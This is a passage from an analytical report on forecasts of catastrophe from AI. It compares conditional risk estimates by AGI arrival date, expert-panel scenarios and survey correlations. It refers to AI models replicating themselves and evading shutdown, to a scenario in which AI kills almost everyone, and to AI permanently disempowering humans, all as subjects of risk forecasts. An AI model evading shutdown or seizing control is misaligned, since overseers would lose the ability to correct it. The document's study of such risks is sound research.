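D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much better, on average, the revised forecast would score than the old one if the revised forecast were right. Small changes near zero count for more on this scale than in percentage points. The study compared each result with the value of learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

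The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once the crux resolves. It equals their present disagreement minus the disagreement they expect to have afterward. If the result is negative, they should expect to move further apart.

The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the median pair for this question, two participants known as Blake and Yael.

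| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, initial forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A positive finding would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. The study combined the pair's probabilities of a positive finding using the geometric mean of their odds, which gave 22%. With that weighting, expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the study's log-based scale, which the study converted to 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly with the same weights gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

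Most near-term signs of AI progress did worse. The median participant in each group saw no value in learning whether US growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, or whether AI working alone would write several published review articles and top-ten apps. Many participants thought 4% growth would be unsurprising and might have little to do with AI. Questions about AI capabilities did better when a yes would suggest that AI was improving itself. The second-best crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month.

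Near-term progress may still be relevant to the risk. The score multiplies how much an answer would change someone's mind by how likely they think that answer is. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Skeptics whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% without contradicting themselves, because today's forecast must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probability.

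Whether explosive growth would occur by 2070 was the most informative question for the concerned group, but it was also among the most divisive between the groups. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no effect. A concerned participant called Vincent gave a 60% risk if it happened and 14% if it didn't, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella, also concerned, gave 1% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The question counted only output from AI under human control, so she reasoned that such growth would show that control was possible.

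The study also scored each crux separately, so several surprises together might change more minds than the individual scores suggest, particularly if they all pointed to AI improving faster than expected. None of the short-run cruxes was simply whether AGI would arrive by 2030, so the low scores do not directly measure how much an early arrival would change anyone's estimate.

The conditional forecasts behind the scores were also fragile. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two increasingly severe disasters by 2030. In hour-long forecasts, the median was 17%, below the group's usual estimate. Concerned participants also expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several became less worried during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

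### Different defaults

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that new technology takes a long time to spread. They thought extinction by 2100 would require a long series of unlikely failures. The concerned group tended to think that survival would require many things to go right. They pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly alongside something much more intelligent. One of them lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than expected.

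Assuming that change will be slow could lead someone both to expect AI dominance late and to estimate a low risk this century. The 2450 date would then be partly a result of the disagreement.

The groups also trusted different evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted demonstrations. Participants were asked how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs.

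In a recorded call, a concerned participant called Wesley pressed Blake on why the world's complexity should favor survival. Blake doubted that adequate safeguards would arrive in time but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley could not see how those views fit together. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all of them.

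Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary disputed parts of this account. One noted that the skeptics' summary of the opposing case left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival needs many things to go right. This omission is significant because the claim was central to the group's reasoning. The full report does include a different argument from a skeptic, who remarked that humanity is at the mercy of any AI with a large enough advantage.

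Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, whereas skeptics could point out that nothing similar had happened before. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against it. That reader also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, since being right would make its work extraordinarily important.

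Another objection was that a preference for long arguments counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also reasons this way about other subjects. If it reasons this way only about AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. The study did not test how the same people reasoned in debates unrelated to AI, so it could not distinguish these possibilities.

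## Forecasts of risk for different arrival dates

The tournament's follow-up survey asked about AGI arriving at any time before 2070, so someone who thought AGI would be far more dangerous in 2028 than in 2068 had to give one figure for both. In autumn 2022, two groups of forecasters gave separate figures for separate arrival periods. Their answers show how quickly each person's estimate of the risk from AGI falls if it arrives later, and can be used to combine one person's risk estimates with another's timeline.

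### The 2022 thread

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, five questions, each about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if AGI arrived in a given period (elifland 2022, *Forecasting thread*). The questions set no deadline for the catastrophe, so if someone's answers fall with later arrival dates, the reason cannot be that later arrival leaves less time for a catastrophe to be counted.

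Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accidentally answered from two accounts and gave nearly identical answers each time. Another pair of accounts also seems to belong to one person, who put the risk if AGI arrives after 2060 at 40% from one account and 21% from the other, so these estimates are rough. Counting each person once leaves 37 who answered for both 2025–2030 and after 2060. Nearly all of them also answered for the two periods in between.

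| AGI arrives | Median risk | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 70% | 50–88% | 3–99% |
| 2030–2040 | 60% | 34–75% | 3–92% |
| 2040–2060 | 45% | 24–50% | 2–84% |
| After 2060 | 34% | 14–45% | 2–63% |

Of the 37 respondents, 35 gave a lower risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI in 2025–2030. The typical respondent's estimate fell by a little more than half, or 38 percentage points. The 25th and 75th percentiles for 2025–2030 were also 38 points apart, so near the middle of this group, estimates differed about as much between respondents as between the two arrival periods.

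Risk estimates further from the middle depended much more on the person than on the arrival date. Seven people put the risk at 18% or less if AGI arrives in 2025–2030, and the next lowest answer was 36%. One of the seven was Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, who answered 12%. Of the other respondents, 28 put the risk above 12% even if AGI arrives after 2060.

If the middle year of each period is used as its date, the median risk falls by about 1.3 percentage points a year between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, and by about one point a year from then until 2050. McAleese similarly guessed that each extra year of alignment research would reduce the risk by one point. The match is weak support, since McAleese was writing in the same year and probably for many of the same readers.

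These readers were far more worried than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median was 3% for the narrower outcome of extinction by 2100. People who chose to answer a thread about AI risk don't represent AI researchers in general, and the amount by which their risk estimates fall with later arrival dates may be as unusual as the estimates themselves. Among the seven least worried respondents, estimates typically fell by only a third.

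The respondents may also have had different technologies in mind. One reader, Roddy MacSween, asked which definition of AGI to use and got no reply. Someone who pictured a system that could barely replace an office worker would have answered a quite different question from someone who pictured a superintelligence.

### Why Lifland's own risk fell slowly

Lifland's answers were among the flattest. They fell by five points from each period to the next, from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060. Lifland also explained them, by dividing an overall 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three ways of succeeding:

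- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense precautions are enough (10%).
- Researchers solve a hard technical problem without much help from governments or agreements between developers, though probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems (20%).
- Researchers solve it with the help of strong coordination, which slows development and leaves time to study systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous (20%).

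Timing hardly matters if alignment is easy. It matters most for the second route, because a later date gives researchers more time and lets the field grow. Lifland was unsure even about this, because a longer wait for AGI could still leave researchers less time to work with strong systems, and the most useful research may happen during that time.

For the third route, Lifland was unsure whether delay would help. The leading developers by then might care less about alignment, which would make agreements harder to reach. But Lifland thought delay would probably help slightly, because it would probably bring more warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to end civilization.

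If the easy route has a 10% chance of success whatever the date, Lifland's figures imply that the other two routes together have a 30% chance when AGI arrives in 2025–2030 and a 45% chance when it arrives after 2060. An extra three decades or more would make success by those routes 1.5 times as likely, which is a large benefit, but the overall risk would still be 45%.

One reader asked whether these numbers meant that a misaligned AGI would always cause a catastrophe. Lifland said no, and doubted that the first misaligned AGI would be capable enough to cause one, especially under a weak definition of AGI. But Lifland thought humanity would very likely have to solve alignment eventually, because it needs powerful aligned systems to fulfill its potential. On that view, surviving the first misaligned AGI is not enough to avoid an existential catastrophe.

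### Steep, flat and rising answers

The steepest declines came from respondents such as tamera, whose estimate of the risk fell from 67% if AGI arrived in 2025–2030 to 10% if it arrived after 2060, and Kakili, whose estimate fell from 60% to 9%. More than half of tamera's decline came between the 2030s and the period from 2040 to 2060, which suggests that a delay of a few years would not have reassured tamera much.

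Kokotajlo's answers also fell, from 90% for 2025–2030 to 75% for the 2030s and 50% for both later periods. Around the same time, he described a slow future that he thought had a better than even chance of going well. In it, humans would still be in control in 2035, with cheap and impressive AI systems that lacked a few key skills. Minor disasters would have served as warnings, governments would understand the risk, and alignment would have had 13 more years of research and perhaps ten times as many experienced top researchers. He expected none of this to be in place if AGI came soon.

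Kokotajlo had made a similar case to Carlsmith, arguing that the risk should be at least 50% if the kind of AI in Carlsmith's first premise became feasible by 2035. He expected that there would then be few or no warning shots, that institutions would be no more competent than they had been during Covid, and that AI would quickly go from dangerous to overwhelming. He conceded that an early date would not make AI systems more inclined to deceive people or take power, but he thought it would make them more able to take power, because developers could soon scale them up further.

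Carlsmith doubted that last step. He thought larger models might make some dangerous systems possible by 2035 without quickly leading to systems far better than humans at almost everything. He also expected warning shots whether the systems came before or after 2035. The steepness of someone's curve therefore depends partly on whether they expect a sudden jump in capability after an early AGI.

Some low and some high estimates of risk changed little with the arrival date. Joel Becker's estimate fell from 10% to 9% for later dates, which leaves little risk for preparation to reduce. The answers from Oliver Habryka's account were 92% for 2025–2030 and 87% for 2040–2060, with no answer for after 2060. People who give answers like these seem to think either that AGI is unlikely to go badly or that a few decades of the usual efforts won't be enough to prevent catastrophe.

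Two respondents gave higher risks for AGI after 2060 than for AGI in 2025–2030. matthew.vandermerwe's estimate rose from 36% to 63%. sbowman gave 18% for 2025–2030, 15% for the 2030s, 35% for 2040–2060 and 45% after 2060. Neither explained why in the thread. sbowman's estimates would make sense for someone who thinks a short delay allows useful preparation but a long one allows new dangers to build up.

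### The Metaculus forecasts

In October 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a similar set of questions, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022). In November 2025 the group forecast of existential risk was 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% if it arrives in 2040–2059 and 15% if it arrives in 2060–2099.

The Metaculus forecasts of risk are lower than the thread's medians in every period. They fall by roughly three percentage points for each year that AGI arrives later between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, by less than one point a year from then until 2050, and hardly at all after that. If these forecasts are right, delaying AGI by about eight years from the late 2020s would reduce the risk more than the next several decades of delay, whereas the thread's medians suggest a much steadier benefit.

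Part of the slope could come from differences in how much time is left for a catastrophe to happen before the questions resolve. Metaculus is due to resolve them in January 2125, so AGI built in 2027 would have almost a century to cause one, while AGI built in 2095 would have only 30 years.

The exact values are also uncertain. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports another reading of the same questions, in which the lowest figure was 9.3% instead of 15%. It also notes that Metaculus forecasters gave only a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 on a much more active question. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, but the essay still describes the two sets of forecasts as incompatible.

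The essay repeats several reasons a forecaster called Linch gave for distrusting such numbers. Forecasters have no incentive to answer well, and some have joked about giving low estimates because nobody will score them if everyone is dead. Linch also thought one of Linch's own comments had moved the group's estimates by about 10%.

### Swapping timelines between forecasters

Lifland also gave probabilities for when AGI would arrive: 1% before 2025, 8% for 2025–2030, 28% for the 2030s, 25% for 2040–2060 and 38% after that. Weighting Lifland's risk for each period by these probabilities gives a total risk of 50.45%, which matches the stated total of about 50%.

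Lifland's timeline can also be combined with other people's conditional risks. Grace's were 12%, 11%, 8% and 4% for successive periods from 2025 onward. She gave none for AGI before 2025, but using 12% there hardly matters because that period has a weight of only 1%. With this timeline, her total risk comes to 7.7% and Kokotajlo's to 60.7%. All three totals, including Lifland's own, use the same timeline, so none of the differences between them comes from expected dates.

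For comparison, a shorter timeline can be built from Kokotajlo's more recent forecast. According to Toby Ord's *Broad timelines*, that forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Spreading these chances evenly within each term, and placing a small part of the remainder in the late 2030s, gives about 37% by 2030, 43% for the 2030s and 20% after 2040. The table below applies both timelines, and two extreme cases in which AGI is certain to arrive in a single period, to four sets of conditional risks.

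| Conditional risks from | AGI certain in 2025–2030 | Kokotajlo's recent timeline | Lifland's 2022 timeline | AGI certain after 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 12% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 34% | 22% | 15% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 76% | 61% | 50% |

Lifland's total stays between 45% and 60% even under the most extreme change of timeline, far above Grace's, which never exceeds 12%. The same change more than triples Metaculus's total, because its forecasts of risk fall steeply for later arrival dates.

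If Grace held Lifland's timeline and Kokotajlo held his own recent one, their total risk estimates would be 8% and 76%. The difference in timelines would account for 10–13% of that gap on a log scale, depending on whose risks for each arrival date one uses when swapping the timelines. Timelines explained a similarly small share of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament.

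Timelines explain more of the gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo. Their totals would be 50% and 76%, a gap of about 25 points. Giving Lifland the shorter timeline closes five of those points, while giving Kokotajlo the longer one closes 15. Timelines therefore account for between 20% and 59% of the gap, depending on whose timeline is changed. The range is wide because Kokotajlo's risk falls faster with later dates than Lifland's does. Timelines can thus be the main reason two people who are both worried about AI disagree about the risk, but they can't be the main reason someone with Grace's views disagrees with someone with Kokotajlo's.

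The result is similar for all 35 people who answered for all four periods from 2025 onward. If they all adopted Lifland's timeline but kept their own conditional risks, their total risks would still range from 2.4% to 71%.

The exercise has two weaknesses as a measure of how much timelines explain. It combines risks from 2022 with a timeline from several years later, though in 2022 Kokotajlo already expected AGI very soon. It also assumes that AGI eventually arrives, since Lifland's chances of arrival add up to 100%, so it understates the effect of timelines for people who doubt that AGI is coming at all. Someone who saw a 30% chance that AGI would never arrive would have to cut their total risk by 30%, whereas moving every arrival to after 2060 cuts Lifland's total by only 11%.

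### Learning that AGI is early and making it early

These curves show the risk that respondents would expect after learning when AGI arrived, and they could also infer something from the date about how people had built it. So if the risk is 60% for AGI in 2025–2030 and 45% for AGI after 2060, it doesn't follow that postponing AGI by several decades would remove 15 points of risk.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example about an election. A forecaster might correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. That wouldn't show that a Democratic victory harms the economy, because a bad economy under a Republican president could both help the Democrats win and continue after the election.

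The same thing can happen with AGI. In the invented example below, the arrival date itself has no effect on the danger, but the forecaster is unsure whether existing methods are enough to build AGI and thinks AGI built that way would be harder to control.

| | Existing methods are enough | New ideas are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that AGI arrives by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
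| Risk of catastrophe, whatever the date | 60% | 30% |

If AGI arrives by 2030, the forecaster becomes 86% confident that existing methods were enough to build it, and the risk is 56%. If AGI arrives later, that confidence drops to 31%, and the risk is 39%. The curve falls by about as much as Lifland's, even though delaying AGI would not make anyone safer, whether or not existing methods are enough. Lifland's stated reasons concern time for research and coordination, so changing confidence in existing methods is unlikely to fully explain Lifland's curve. Most respondents gave no reasons, and their answers could reflect either effect or both.

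Conditioning on an arrival date can also hide a benefit of delay. Kokotajlo was surprised by how high his risk estimates were for later periods. He had often said that things would probably be fine if AGI came as late as some other researchers expected, and he thought his overall estimate would be below 50% if he shared their timelines. But he firmly expected AGI soon, so when he imagined it arriving in 2042, he had to explain why it had taken so long. One possibility was that a frightening accident in 2025 had led to a 15-year ban, which ended when North Korea built AGI anyway. By then the necessary computing power would be cheap and progress could be very sudden. Scenarios like this raised his risk estimate for late arrival.

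This matters for the swaps above, which gave Kokotajlo a longer timeline but kept his conditional risks the same. If he came to expect AGI in the 2040s because he decided it was harder to build than he had thought, he would no longer need bans and accidents to explain the delay. The risk he assigns to late arrival would probably fall too, so changing his timeline could lower his total risk by more than the swap did.

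To estimate the effect of a delay, a forecaster has to compare futures that are alike except for the delay. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo later wrote with colleagues, comes close to doing this. It follows a single history until a committee has to choose between racing on and slowing down. In one ending the company races, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the writers had also tried to produce a good ending for a world in which alignment needed much more time, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic. Their difficulty shows that the effect of a delay depends on how people bring it about, which a forecast conditioned only on the arrival date does not specify.

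Alexander describes a more systematic method. Forecasters give separate answers for many combinations of circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in the factor of interest. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but perhaps not for AI forecasters. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can make causal forecasts. In the game, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

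Newer forecasts have the same ambiguity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four AI models raised their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed that the leading model would score unusually well on a capability index six months later. The increase could reflect having less time to prepare, or evidence that AI was already closer to dangerous abilities than the models had estimated. A panel of human experts faced a similar ambiguity in 2026 when it considered scenarios of slow and rapid progress.

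## An expert panel on rapid and slow AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same large group of people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the eighth survey, or wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. In the ninth, in May and June, it estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe twice, once assuming slow progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

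### Who answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The 2022 tournament had only about 30 AI experts, so a few experts changing their minds would affect this panel's results much less.

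Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The accuracy prizes probably do little to improve forecasts about 2100.

People who worry about AI may be more willing to join the panel. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The organizers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety. They reweight the answers to correct for the difference, and report that doing so made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves. But those waves did not ask about catastrophe, where such ties would probably affect answers most.

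### Nearly equal timelines

The AGI question used a demanding definition. A system had to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this agreement, assuming it happened.

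The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s.

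In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI to arrive 14 years later than the median AI expert did. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected it slightly earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

When both groups put the probability of arrival at 80%, that probability can't explain any gap between their catastrophe estimates for 2100. The three-year difference in dates would give superforecasters 53 years of exposure compared with the experts' 50, which would raise the superforecasters' estimates by about 6% if risk builds up steadily. In 2022 the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. If a gap like that remains, it must come from what the two groups expect AGI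 to do and how well they expect people to respond.

Superforecasters may no longer be the less worried group, at least about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert a 62% chance, of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. These forecasts are little evidence of either group's views on the worst outcomes, about which the two groups disagreed most in 2022.

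Views about the next few years can also differ when the medians are equal. The AGI question depends on a vote, so a panelist who expects the others to be slow to recognize AGI would give a later date than their own view of the technology implies.

### Catastrophe after slow and rapid progress

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has put it to use. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional.

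| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come from people | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Business | Helps staff resolve most customer complaints | Runs projects lasting several days | Runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives |
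| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home as well as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe in the forecasts below means AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The figures are the experts' medians.

| Catastrophe by | After slow progress | After rapid progress | Ratio |
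|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is highest for 2030 partly because the slow scenario rules out very powerful AI before then. The 0.08% is therefore the estimated chance that fairly limited AI causes an enormous disaster. Rapid progress has a much smaller effect on some lesser harms. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be about 52% higher after rapid progress ($70 billion) than after slow progress ($46 billion).

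In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

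Those accidents might still come too late. The median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. This implies about a 16% chance by 2031, when the rapid scenario would already have arrived. But that forecast covers all the scenarios, and rapid progress would presumably bring accidents sooner.

Panelists seem to have thought that rapid progress would add new danger, rather than only lead people to blame AI for more disasters because it was involved in everything. Some panelists did argue that a catastrophe without any AI involvement was becoming hard to imagine. But if the fivefold difference came only from what people blamed, the total risk from all causes would stay the same. The median expert put that total at 15% by 2100 after rapid progress, leaving about 5% for causes other than AI. After slow progress, AI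 made up roughly 30% of the total, so its 2% implies a total of about 7%, again with about 5% for other causes. The subtraction is rough because it uses medians.

### How much the pace changes the total

The overall risk is the average of the risks in each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability. According to Murphy and colleagues, the average expert in 2025 gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The institute's summary of the ninth wave has no risk figure for moderate progress, so the first column below shows assumed values. The middle row uses 4.5%, the geometric mean of 2% and 10%, while the other rows assume moderate progress is as safe as slow progress or as dangerous as rapid progress. When the weight on rapid progress changes, the other two weights keep the same ratio to each other.

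| Assumed risk after moderate progress | Total with 10% on rapid | With 23% | With 30% | With 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| 4.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 8.4% |

In the middle row, doubling the weight on rapid progress from 23% to 46% raises the total risk from 5.1% to 6.5%, an increase of 29%. That increase could range from 9% to 48%, depending on the assumption about moderate progress. The middle half of experts gave rapid progress a weight between 10% and 30%, which moves the total risk only from 4.2% to 5.5%. Superforecasters gave it an average weight of 14% in 2025, which, combined with the experts' risks, gives a total of 4.5%.

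Given these conditional risks, even someone certain of rapid progress would put the total risk at only 10%. In the 2023 debate, the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity, a far worse event. The median LEAP expert could not reach that estimate by changing timelines alone.

Similarly, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about the pace of progress.

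The scenario weights may not be probabilities. The organizers asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but at first reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the project's first results, drew a comparison with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute then corrected its wording.

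The panel's AGI dates suggest that the experts' real probability of rapid progress is below 23%. Their medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while the rapid scenario describes AI at least as capable, along with highly skilled robots, by 2030. The rapid scenario only has to match what happens better than the other two do, which makes it more likely, but 23% is still hard to reconcile with the AGI dates. If the real probability were 10%, doubling it to 20% would raise the total from 4.2% to 4.9%.

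Experts may also have come to see rapid progress as more likely since 2025. Those who answered both the first and eighth waves raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, a small change on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9.

One reader of titotal's post objected that even the slow scenario assumed extremely fast progress, which might have skewed the answers. That objection looks weaker now, because METR reported in May 2026 that an Anthropic model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success, more than four years before the scenario's deadline.

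### Early, fast or more capable

A panelist considering the rapid scenario has to imagine powerful AI arriving early and the world changing quickly. They may also expect AI to be more capable in the long run, because such fast progress would suggest that few obstacles remain. Any of these beliefs, or all of them together, could explain the fivefold difference.

Differences in the number of years spent with AGI could produce that ratio by 2100 if slow progress left an average of about 13 such years, compared with 70 after rapid progress. This is conceivable, since the panel gave a 20% chance of no AGI this century, and many of those futures would begin with slow progress. But the annual risk after slow progress should then rise late in the century, as AGI arrives. The medians imply that it falls, from about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.02% afterward.

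After rapid progress, the yearly risk falls from about 0.2% to 0.1% over the same periods, so even after 2050 it remains four to five times the risk after slow progress. Panelists seem to have thought that slow progress before 2030 would make the world safer for the rest of the century. They may have expected people to be better prepared when AGI came, or expected AI never to become as powerful. Or they may have chosen a figure for one scenario and scaled it for the other, which would produce a steady ratio even if they had no detailed view of the later decades.

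Separating these explanations would require different questions. Forecasters could isolate the effect of early arrival by comparing a world that reaches the rapid scenario's level of AI in 2030 with one that reaches it in 2050 at a similar speed. They could isolate the effect of speed by comparing two worlds that both reach that level in 2050, one through steady improvement and the other through a sudden jump after a long plateau. If speed is the main danger, postponing AGI would help little unless it also arrived more gradually.

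### Deaths and loss of control

Because the forecasts are based on deaths, they leave out a future in which AI permanently takes control from people but lets them live. This probably matters more for the rapid scenario, where AI could run companies and outperform the best researchers, so the risk of losing control might differ between the scenarios by more than a factor of five. But the forecasts include a disaster that kills 10% of humanity even if the survivors rebuild within a few decades. The experts' 10% forecast for rapid progress could therefore be higher or lower than their estimate of existential risk.

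The panel did forecast one political harm that need not involve mass deaths. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two more will be classed as authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

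## Surveys: shared beliefs behind early dates and high risk

People who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the link looks weak in the few samples where researchers have measured it. They usually express such a link as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for, so an r of 0.3 accounts for 9%. The two most relevant correlations account for about 6% and 11%.

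### How closely dates and risk go together

In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. In the survey, AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. To measure views on risk, the organizers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

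| | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

Everyone gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, so their probabilities of arrival by 2100 can differ by at most a factor of two. But the highest risk estimate is 19 times the lowest.

The correlation between respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates was −0.25. Earlier dates went with higher risk estimates, but the dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 respondents, the plausible range for the correlation is about −0.48 to just above zero.

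If the dates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this correlation means that each year earlier someone expects AGI goes with a risk estimate about 1.6 percentage points higher. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 would typically give a risk about eight points higher than someone who expects it in 2036. If the risk built up steadily, five extra years of exposure would explain less than two of those points. Most of the difference would then have to come from having less time to prepare or from some other belief that goes with early dates.

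The wording probably weakened the link. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Some excluded futures in which human values survive even though humans no longer make the decisions.

The dates respondents expected were more clearly related to their priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward devoting more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward devoting fewer.

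*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The anonymized responses are public and could give a more precise answer, but no one seems to have published the correlation between these researchers' individual dates and risk estimates. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts gave many questions to only some respondents, chosen at random, but nearly everyone answered questions mentioning human extinction. At least 1,600 also gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A sample of that size is enough to measure a correlation to within about 0.05.

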